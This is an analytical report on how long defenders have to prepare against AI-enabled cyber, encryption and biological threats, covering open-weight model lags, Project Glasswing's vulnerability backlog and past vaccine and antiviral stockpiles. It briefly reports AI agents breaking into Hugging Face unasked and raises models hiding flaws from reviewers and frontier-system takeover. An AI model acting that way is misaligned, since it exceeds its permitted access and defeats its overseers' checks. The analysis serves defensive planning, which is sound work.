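Each of the four positions in this debate relies on one variable in the formula. People who build now start before the warning, which adds their head start to W. People who wait for AI's help are counting on a large s. Preparing to respond reduces a, for instance by keeping spare controllers in a warehouse, and restricting AI makes W longer. Once AI is fast, shortening a or lengthening W by a month helps more than raising s further. For example, doubling s from 10 to 20 saves the water company less than a month.

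The formula simplifies real projects. If engineers can rewrite code while they wait for the controllers, the job takes less time than the sum of its parts. If a developer pauses its models halfway through the job, s drops back toward one. Attackers also use AI, so the same advance can raise s and shorten W. A model that made the desk work 30 times faster instead of ten would save the company 1.2 months, but if it also let attackers strike two months sooner, the company would be worse off.

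### How long the windows have been

One way to estimate W for misuse is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A defender who reacts when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability has roughly that long before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, compared with around three months in its estimate the previous October. On an index that combines many tests, the open models were eight points behind, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

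A newer comparison gives a similar range. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights came out. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, was 175. The best open model by then, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since.

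A water company cares more about a model's hacking ability than about its general scores. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

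The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how software works. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. In one of them, an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks.

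By October, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI used a different index, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened since July, but both results suggest that open models trail by longer in hacking than in general ability. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American evaluation found a later model, Kimi K3, ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

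All these lags measure how long open models took to reach past levels, and the next level might take them more or less time. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The average can mislead too. Chinese models, including closed ones, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. A defense that takes seven months would have been late whenever the gap was shorter than average.

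An attacker who steals a closed model or gets around its safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one. But AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds on them may fail against a real company. Attackers also need time to plan. The cost will slow few of them down, because AISI estimates that a full run on one of its networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

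These cyber lags don't carry over to biology, so they give a health ministry no basis for planning on a six-month window for engineered pathogens. AISI says people can't use its result to judge other abilities.

Another measure is how quickly a single developer's models become more dangerous. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, dated February 5, 2026, OpenAI for the first time treated a model it was launching as "High" on its scale of hacking ability, doing so as a precaution. About seven months later, on September 1, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical", in *Path to Astra*. This is only one interval, on a scale that OpenAI wrote and applied itself, so it is a poor basis for expecting the next one to last as long.

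The water company's 7.8-month job fits only the older of these windows and is too long even for the top of AISI's range. If the company kept controllers in stock and cut *a* from six months to four, it would need 5.8 months and could finish within the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured.

An earlier start would help more. If the company had begun when OpenAI first used the "High" label, it would have had seven months before the first "Critical" model. If open models then took another six months to match that model, the company would have had 13 months before anyone could download one as capable. Even a threefold speed-up would have been enough, because the job would have taken 12 months. But the company would have had to act on a warning about an ability that no model yet had.

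### What a faster takeoff would do to the windows

Forecasters disagree about whether future windows will be this long. The worse ending of *AI 2027* comes in mid-2030. Buterin expects slower progress than that, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect no takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a century of technological progress in a decade, on the assumption that AI research effort will overtake human effort and keep growing.

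That forecast starts from two trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these trends give more than tenfold growth a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume that this will continue, because they think training runs can grow perhaps another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stop them, probably within a decade. If algorithms improve 1,000-fold in the same period, the combined growth averages about fivefold a year. So their forecast allows for growth at around half today's rate.

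The main dispute is over how much technology will speed up once AI can do research. MacAskill and Moorhouse lean toward the view that a shortage of ideas limits progress, so millions of AIs doing research would speed it up enormously. Kapoor and Narayanan lean toward the view that laboratories, factories and customers limit it, so those AIs would mostly wait for results.

Slow change won't necessarily give defenders time, because attackers don't face the same delays. If hospitals are slow to adopt AI, a will stay large for them even though W may be only months. Slow economic change helps defenders mainly where the attacker also needs factories or laboratories.

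Open models' lag behind the frontier could also shrink in a faster takeoff. In early 2026, they were eight points behind, a gap the frontier had covered in about four months. If the frontier moved twice as fast and the gap stayed the same, the lag would be two months. Open developers might instead fall further behind, because the leading companies would have the best AI researchers. That would give people more time to prepare for misuse, but it would also concentrate power and would not delay a takeover by a system at the frontier.

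If a century of technological change happened in a decade, a three-year procurement would span 30 years of change at the old pace. A government that ordered equipment in the first year might receive something designed for threats that no longer mattered. Even in a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it, the start date matters a great deal. A three-year project that starts with the four-year doubling of world output finishes a year before that doubling ends. If it starts only when output begins to double within a single year, it finishes two years after that doubling ends.

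Defenders may also fail to see the fast part coming. Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst before 2016 trying to predict when computers would work out the shapes of complex proteins. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in a regular competition had risen from about 14 percent to 32 percent. Extending that line would have led the analyst to expect near-experimental accuracy in the 2070s. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached it in 2020. Protein folding may be an unusually favorable case, since researchers had many known protein structures to train on, but a defender who set W by extending the old trend would have been wrong by half a century.

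### How long defenses take

Defenders may have only months, but many public projects take years. Generous and colleagues argue that military planners have relied on weapons programs and science moving at roughly compatible speeds, and that AI will end this. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

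Laws are slow too, and their deadlines can move. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first set of duties will now start 16 months later than planned, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

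In 2024, the American standards agency NIST published its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for switching to such encryption, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

| Defense or rule | Start | Finish | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Columbia-class submarine | 2020 | Due 2031 | About 11 years | Generous and colleagues |
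| Modest changes to a nuclear warhead | Varies | Varies | About 10 years | Generous and colleagues |
| Switch to post-quantum encryption | First standards, 2024 | Deadlines run to 2035 | Up to 11 years | Parekh |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Law in force, August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 3 years 4 months and 4 years | National Law Review |
| COVID vaccine under Operation Warp Speed | 2020 | 2020 | 9 months | IFP |

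These totals don't show how much of each project AI could shorten. AI might produce a submarine's drawings much faster, but the submarine also needs welding and sea trials. Much of the time a law takes is spent on negotiation and on a deliberate delay so that companies can prepare.

Protecting power grids also involves some work that AI could speed up and some that it couldn't. Suppose a utility needs 24 months to get a spare large transformer, the machine that changes the voltage of electricity at a substation, and AI could do the four months of design and paperwork almost instantly. Unless the utility already had a spare, it would still wait 20 months for a factory to wind the coils and test the transformer and for a haulier to move it to the site.

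The time needed to improve ventilation depends more on the building. A school can plug in a portable air filter on the day it arrives. If it has to replace the ducts, it must find the money, hire a contractor and wait for a holiday when the classrooms are empty. AI could help plan the work for thousands of schools at once, but they would then compete for the same contractors in the same summer.

Operation Warp Speed is the best evidence that a isn't fixed, because it relied on money and urgency long before today's AI. Officials can also act quickly in an emergency, as the White House did when it banned access to Mythos. So people who favor waiting can fairly object that an emergency response would be faster than today's lead times suggest.

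This objection is strongest for delays that people impose on themselves, such as a purchasing rule that a minister can suspend. It is weaker for delays that no one can suspend, such as the time it takes to build a factory or to see whether a vaccine protects people. Even nine months is longer than the recent cyber windows, and Warp Speed had a head start because scientists already knew a good deal about related coronaviruses.

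Robert Kennedy, who helped his brother handle the Cuban missile crisis, gave another reason not to count on speed. He later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and far riskier course. A government can respond sooner by deciding faster, but it may choose the wrong defense.

### When the damage starts before the warning

Encryption is the clearest case in which waiting fails no matter how good the warning is. A spy can store a government's encrypted messages today and read them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, writes that officials take this seriously because some data collected now could still do damage if decrypted a decade later.

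Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, reduced the problem to an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data has to stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to safe encryption, and z the years until someone can break the old kind. There is a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose the messages name informants, who will be in danger for ten years after each message. The switch will take nine years, and a quantum computer able to read the messages will arrive in 15. The government would finish switching six years before the computer existed, but it is already late because 10 + 9 is more than 15. A message sent in year eight has to stay secret until year 18, and a spy who recorded it can read it three years before then. Everything sent between years five and nine is exposed, and those four years are the amount by which x + y exceeds z.

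AI could help a government that starts now. If AI cut the switch from nine years to one, the total would be 11 years, and every message would stay secret for as long as it had to. But if the government waits for a warning, AI can't protect the messages already sent. Even if officials learn that the computer is three years away and AI lets them replace all their encryption that afternoon, spies will still be able to read the previous seven years of messages while the informants are in danger.

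In this case, the timing test needs an extra term and becomes x + a + b/s ≤ W, with all times in the same unit. AI can't shorten the years of secrecy, so they count in full. For the informants, the government needs at least ten years of warning even if the switch takes no time.

Encryption also protects things that don't need to stay secret, such as software updates. A digital signature lets a computer check that an update came from the right company. A criminal who learns to forge signatures in 2040 can't use them to install a false update in 2030, so x is close to zero, and the company mainly has to finish switching before forgery becomes possible. An agency with limited staff could therefore switch its most sensitive messages first.

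AI may also change z or weaken the new encryption before everyone has adopted it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that its unreleased models had found. One describes a theoretically faster way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards. The method is faster only for keys far longer than anyone uses. At real key lengths it is much slower than known attacks, and Anthropic couldn't turn it into a practical threat.

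In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind of mathematics that both standards use, than in unstructured ones. It recommends that organizations continue their current switch, combine methods in hybrid systems, and build systems in which they can quickly replace a flawed method. In a hybrid system, an attacker has to break both the old method and the new one. A system with easily replaceable methods reduces the time needed for the next switch, but an organization has to install it before that switch begins.

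WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* reports that a group of leading cryptographers reviewed the findings before publication and called for more investment in testing encryption and in designing systems that can withstand failures. Parekh quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the National Security Agency had urged agencies and businesses to upgrade immediately, while government cybersecurity agencies said recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Mosca's inequality shows how both statements can be true. If data has to stay secret for ten years and the switch to new encryption takes nine, people have to hurry even when an attack is 15 years away, because the two periods add up to 19 years.

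### What passes and what fails

Defenders who start when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and who have the four to seven months that AISI measured, can succeed with defenses that use equipment, staff and legal powers they already have. A bank can change its encryption method if its system was built to allow that. A hospital can hand out respirators it has stored, and software companies can write fixes, though their customers still have to install them. A government can issue an order under an existing law. In all these cases, *a* is small because someone did the slow work earlier.

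A new vaccine developed at Warp Speed's pace would miss a seven-month window by two months. Having a factory ready could save those two months, and so could a warning that came before any model had the ability. Replacing grid equipment, rebuilding ventilation, passing a major law and switching a whole country's encryption would all miss the window by much more, so to finish them in time, people have to start before they know they need them.

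Being late matters less for some threats than for others. A water company that finishes its defenses three months after criminals get a new hacking model is exposed for those months, but it may not be attacked, or may recover if it is. It is then protected against later attacks. A pandemic could spread around the world in the same three months. If spies have already copied secrets, finishing late can't undo the theft, but it stops them from copying more.

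The lag of open-weight models gives defenders no time against a takeover by a frontier system, and the warning could even come after the takeover. OpenAI learned a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended that its own agents had probably carried it out. A delay like that makes W negative, and then no speed-up can satisfy the test. The developer has to secure its own computers before it trains the model.

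## What AI has and has not sped up in software security

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether AI can speed up a defense once the threat is visible. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix their software before attackers got an equally capable model. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

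After a flaw is found, someone has to check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write a patch that users then have to install. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and wrote an attack that would let a criminal forge a bank's digital certificate and run a perfect copy of its website. wolfSSL's developers have patched the flaw, but a device that contains the library stays vulnerable until its maker sends out an update and the owner installs it.

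### Finding flaws

AI has made the biggest difference in finding flaws. Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and by late May had found 23,019 candidate flaws.

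Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But no human team could have found so many so quickly.

### Checking them

A candidate vulnerability may be only a crash or a guess, so Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidates. Reviewers had examined 6,376, about a sixth, and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step". It had sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review, which left roughly 28,000 to examine. Even if the firms did all their reviews in the seven months after the launch, they would need more than two and a half years to finish the rest at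 that pace.

Confirming that a bug is real doesn't show whether it matters. The open-source program curl, which transfers data over the internet, runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, curl's maintainers signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source code and sends maintainers the results. On November 5, they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email.

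*curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the findings. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The fix suggested for another would have created the weakness it was meant to remove.

Curl's confirmation rate of 11 percent and Anthropic's 94 percent measure different things. Curl's rate counts only reports it confirmed as vulnerabilities, though 41 of the 45 reports (91 percent) described a real defect. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the reviewing firm thinks it is real, even if the maintainers don't plan to fix it. Curl had also recently raised its bar for calling a bug a vulnerability, so other projects might confirm a larger share.

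Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Claude's ratings are therefore little help to a maintainer deciding which of many reports to read first.

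Human review of a model's findings can't reveal a flaw that the model deliberately left out, so defenders who distrusted the model would want to scan the same code with other developers' models.

### Reporting and patching

By May 22, Anthropic estimated that it had told open-source maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and it knew of patches for 75. A patch took two weeks on average. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

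Anthropic gave two reasons to expect a better result later. By convention, developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, and much of that time was still left. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing the fixes, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures for reports and patches of all severities. Anthropic has since updated them, and the numbers have grown.

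| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 percent to 12 percent. But the 90 days for every flaw Anthropic had reported by May 22 had ended by August 20. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, about 60 percent of the reports would still have had no patch in November. Some didn't need one because they were duplicates or, like most of curl's, weren't really vulnerabilities. The true shortfall is therefore smaller, but counting too early can no longer explain it.

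Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data. He objected that Anthropic refused to release details and expected people to trust it.

Anthropic partly addresses this criticism by publishing a ledger of flaws. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic first posts a hash for each flaw, a short code computed from the full description. It publishes the description once the disclosure period is over, and anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. But the ledger has only 7,349 entries, so outsiders can't examine the other 30,000 or so candidates.

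The number of patches is also disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Between early September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Garrity suspects that Anthropic hasn't reviewed the data carefully enough.

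The ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, a label Anthropic uses when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. Garrity misreads the label as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. The 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for his claim. Even on the higher count, maintainers had patched fewer than 2 percent of the candidates.

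### Why the reports pile up

The test a + b/s ≤ W describes one job, but maintainers have a queue of them. In August 2026, the team behind OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, said its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

Suppose a team can handle 20 reports a month. It keeps up when nine arrive each month, but when 70 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a month. After six months it reaches 300 reports, and a new one waits 15 months. If AI doubles the team's speed, the backlog after six months is only 180 reports and the wait is four and a half months. But if AI only speeds up finding flaws, more reports arrive and the wait gets longer.

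Some of the extra work is sorting out duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, complained that few of the people who report a flaw to curl help to fix it. Bressers (2026), in *The curl summer of Bliss with Daniel and Stefan*, says that finding a vulnerability now takes far less effort, while fixing one takes as much as before.

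AI can also write patches. Anthropic includes a suggested fix when its tools produce one, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Stenberg found some of the fixes suggested for curl almost exactly right, but more often somebody still had to read an overlong report, work out the problem and write the fix. When he described the results, 11 of the bugs were still open.

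Curl's maintainers were so tired that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) thought this was possibly their best decision in a long while, though he couldn't yet know whether attackers had gained from it. In the autumn, someone reported a flaw that curl rated "high", only the third to get that rating since 2021. The team brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix it, along with 21 less serious flaws. So maintainers can't safely ignore the reports, even though most are tedious.

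### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla fared much better. Its engineers used an earlier Anthropic model to find 22 security bugs, which they fixed in Firefox 148. They then used Mythos Preview to find 271 more, which they fixed in Firefox 150, released in April. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla as saying that the team had been working around the clock since February. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, thinks the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can at last find them all.

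Mozilla and the volunteers got very different results from the same model because Mozilla pays people to work on Firefox. Its engineers know the code, don't have to persuade a stranger to read a report, and can decide what goes into the next release.

Other companies have also fixed their own code quickly. Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic says that in the product's first three weeks, customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The comparison is rough, since many companies were involved and some of their flaws may have been easy to fix. SecurityWeek reports that a person still has to approve each repair before the company uses it.

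Companies can also pay to fix open-source code that they depend on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes a project with 20,000 engineers and $5 billion from IBM and Red Hat. The project fixed more than 400 flaws in basic Java libraries in about four months. It also adapts fixes to the older versions that banks and other customers still run, so they can secure their systems without breaking them.

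In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations to join Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many partners were already using the model to write patches and to check code before release. But Anthropic's dashboard covers only open-source software, so it doesn't show how many flaws a water company, for example, has found or fixed in its own systems.

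### Getting patches onto computers

Organizations were already getting slower at installing patches before Mythos existed. Verizon's annual report on data breaches studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025. It looked at flaws that the American government lists as already exploited by attackers, which people should fix first. The organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of them, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 days to 43.

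One reason is that there was more to fix. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the typical organization faced about 50 percent more critical vulnerabilities than the year before. Saeed Abbasi, whose company supplied some of the data, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that Verizon's report compares the situation to a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

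Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, for a total of about two months. That is shorter than the four-to-seven-month gap AISI measured between the best closed models and open-weight ones. But the total leaves out the time a flaw spends waiting for review or in a maintainer's queue, and many organizations take much longer than 43 days to install a patch or never finish.

Sometimes the user can't install a patch at all. A large American power company found an old copy of curl's library in a Windows folder and asked curl's developers to update it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, replied that they couldn't. Thousands of Windows programs include their own copy of the library, and only whoever built a copy can safely replace it, so the company first had to find out which program the old one belonged to. The fix had existed for some time, and the company would have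 had the same problem even if AI had written it in seconds.

### What attackers have gained

AI helps attackers with the early steps as well, and they can skip most of the later ones. A criminal who finds a flaw needs only an attack that works on some of his targets, so he doesn't have to write a careful report or wait for a volunteer. A published patch can help him too, because he can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong.

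It is harder to show that this has led to more successful attacks. Verizon found that exploiting software flaws had become the most common way into an organization's systems. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) links this to AI and reports that attackers now need hours instead of months. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes it to slow patching, and notes that Verizon collected its data before attackers began using AI widely to look for flaws.

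VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had patched the worst flaws in time, which was the purpose of the program. And it excludes the thousands of flaws that Anthropic hasn't published. VulnCheck itself warned in June that attackers might find those first.

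Attackers may not need Mythos to find vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that eight open-weight models detected one of Mythos's best-known discoveries, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. It also mentions a test by Cisco, a Glasswing partner, in which six leading models scanned 1.8 billion lines of code and the results didn't depend on Mythos. The FreeBSD result is weaker evidence than it seems, because recognizing a known flaw can be much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. But if other models can do even part of this work, early access to Mythos gave defenders less of a lead than Anthropic intended.

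The models can carry out attacks as well as search for vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to.

### What early access achieved

Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggested that a few weeks of private access might have been enough for Glasswing's partners to patch their code. That seems about right for Mozilla, but it was far too little for volunteer projects, many of which had still not patched flaws that Anthropic reported in the spring.

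In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. Open-source maintainers may therefore still have most of the work left when their head start ends. Companies that own their code and can update it have benefited a good deal from the head start.

A program like Glasswing would do more good if the selected defenders got help with patches as well as a model that finds flaws. Anthropic moved in this direction in August, when it set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits. The Next Web (2026) reports that grants will go to patching widely used projects, automating the work, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But credits pay for more AI labor, and the main shortage is of people who can review what the AI produces.

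### What would have helped beforehand

More maintainers would have shortened the queue most directly. Many important projects depend on one person, often unpaid, as Higgins describes in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*. In October 2026, OpenAI researchers found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, that put a large number of sites at risk. Companies can hire engineers after such a scare, but an existing project may not accept their fixes right away. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, says open source has always relied on trust between people, which makes working with existing projects the tricky part. By the time Mythos arrived, a company that began paying for maintenance in 2023 would have had people whom those projects trusted.

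Automatic updates would have shortened the last step. They work well for a browser, which can restart in seconds, but a water company can't let its pump controllers restart whenever a supplier publishes a patch. A faulty update could also stop every pump at once. The water company could still keep an accurate list of the components inside each program it runs. With such a list, the power company would have known immediately whom to ask about its old copy of curl.

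Memory-safe code would have prevented many of the flaws, so nobody would have had to find, report or patch them. A program in an older language such as C can read or write outside the memory it has set aside, or use memory it has already released, and attackers exploit both mistakes. Languages such as Rust block nearly all of these errors. On Anthropic's dashboard, 65 of the 95 flaws with a public entry in the main vulnerability catalog are of these two types.

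The benefit of memory-safe languages varies a lot between projects. Stenberg estimates that one would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed so far in 2026. The forged bank certificates in wolfSSL came from a mistake in checking certificates, which a programmer can make in any language. Anthropic's list may also overstate the benefit, because memory errors often crash a program, which an AI system can easily notice.

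AI has made it much cheaper to rewrite software in a safer language. In 2026, someone used AI agents to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, and reported spending $8,600. Meanwhile, curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs in the original, and the Rust version had none of those fixes. Someone would have to keep maintaining the Rust version for years to keep it safe.

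## Whether biological defenses can be built without knowing the threat

Memory-safe code blocks a whole class of attacks, but a vaccine or drug usually works against only one disease or a few related ones. A government that buys one years ahead therefore has to guess which disease will come. A threat-agnostic defense, such as a mask that filters any germ out of the air, doesn't require that guess. The United States and Britain both made such guesses about disease threats in the 2000s, and official investigators later examined the results.

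### Smallpox in the United States

In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that American health workers could volunteer for smallpox vaccination in case terrorists released the virus. He said the government had no information that an attack was imminent. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the first stage was supposed to reach about 500,000 people in 30 days. The second would offer the vaccine to as many as 10 million, including firefighters and police.

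Smallpox vaccination began on January 24, 2003. Ten weeks later, the program had reached about 6 percent of its first target, according to *Smallpox Vaccination*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had received the vaccine, or 8 percent of the target.

In two surveys in late 2002, before the program began, 61 and 73 percent of respondents, most of them emergency department staff, said they were willing to have the smallpox vaccine. But it carried known risks, and the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* concludes that the government never properly explained why it had chosen smallpox or why the matter was urgent. In March 2003, three people died of heart attacks soon after vaccination. Researchers later found no evidence that the vaccine had raised the risk of heart attacks, though the military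 did find a likely link to heart inflammation. Weekly vaccinations had fallen from several thousand to a few hundred by the end of April, and in August 2004 five people got the vaccine.

The campaign also took staff away from other work. In a March 2003 survey, 79 percent of local health agencies said it had harmed their preparations for other kinds of bioterrorism. Some departments delayed childhood vaccinations, and one county struggled to find resources for a tuberculosis outbreak.

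The program failed because it protected few people against smallpox and left many agencies less ready for other threats. The fact that no smallpox attack followed doesn't prove the program was a mistake, because most precautions against rare disasters go unused. One university health system chose a less disruptive plan, under which it would vaccinate its staff only if a case appeared anywhere in the world, officials reported a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two sites approved to store it. It could wait because the government already had vaccine in stock.

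### Influenza in Britain

Britain's health department prepared for influenza by buying nearly 40 million units of the antiviral Tamiflu for £424 million between 2006 and 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). The department spent another £136 million on a similar drug, Relenza, in case a new strain resisted Tamiflu.

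An influenza pandemic arrived in 2009 but was milder than planners had feared. Over the next few years, patients used 2.4 million units of Tamiflu and the government wrote off ten million. It wrote off 6.5 million of those, worth £74 million, because health services had kept poor records of how they stored them. Many patients probably also got the drug too late, since they need to start it within 48 hours of their first symptoms.

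Reviewers agree that Tamiflu shortens the illness but disagree about whether it prevents deaths. The auditors thought the stockpile was probably justified, even on cautious estimates of how well the drug works. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* reaches a similar conclusion, provided that at least 56 percent of the patients who would otherwise have died receive antivirals. In the 2009 pandemic, 75 percent of British hospital patients with influenza received them.

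The guess turned out wrong in 2020, when the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus, which Tamiflu doesn't work against. The government had ranked pandemic influenza first among civil emergencies, ahead of coastal flooding and a major terrorist attack, according to the UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works*. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), the chair says that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". One vital thing it lacked, she says, was a system that officials could expand quickly to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected.

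Such a system would also have helped against influenza. Buying Tamiflu was reasonable, but Britain had too few defenses that would work against any other disease.

### Why a longer list is not enough

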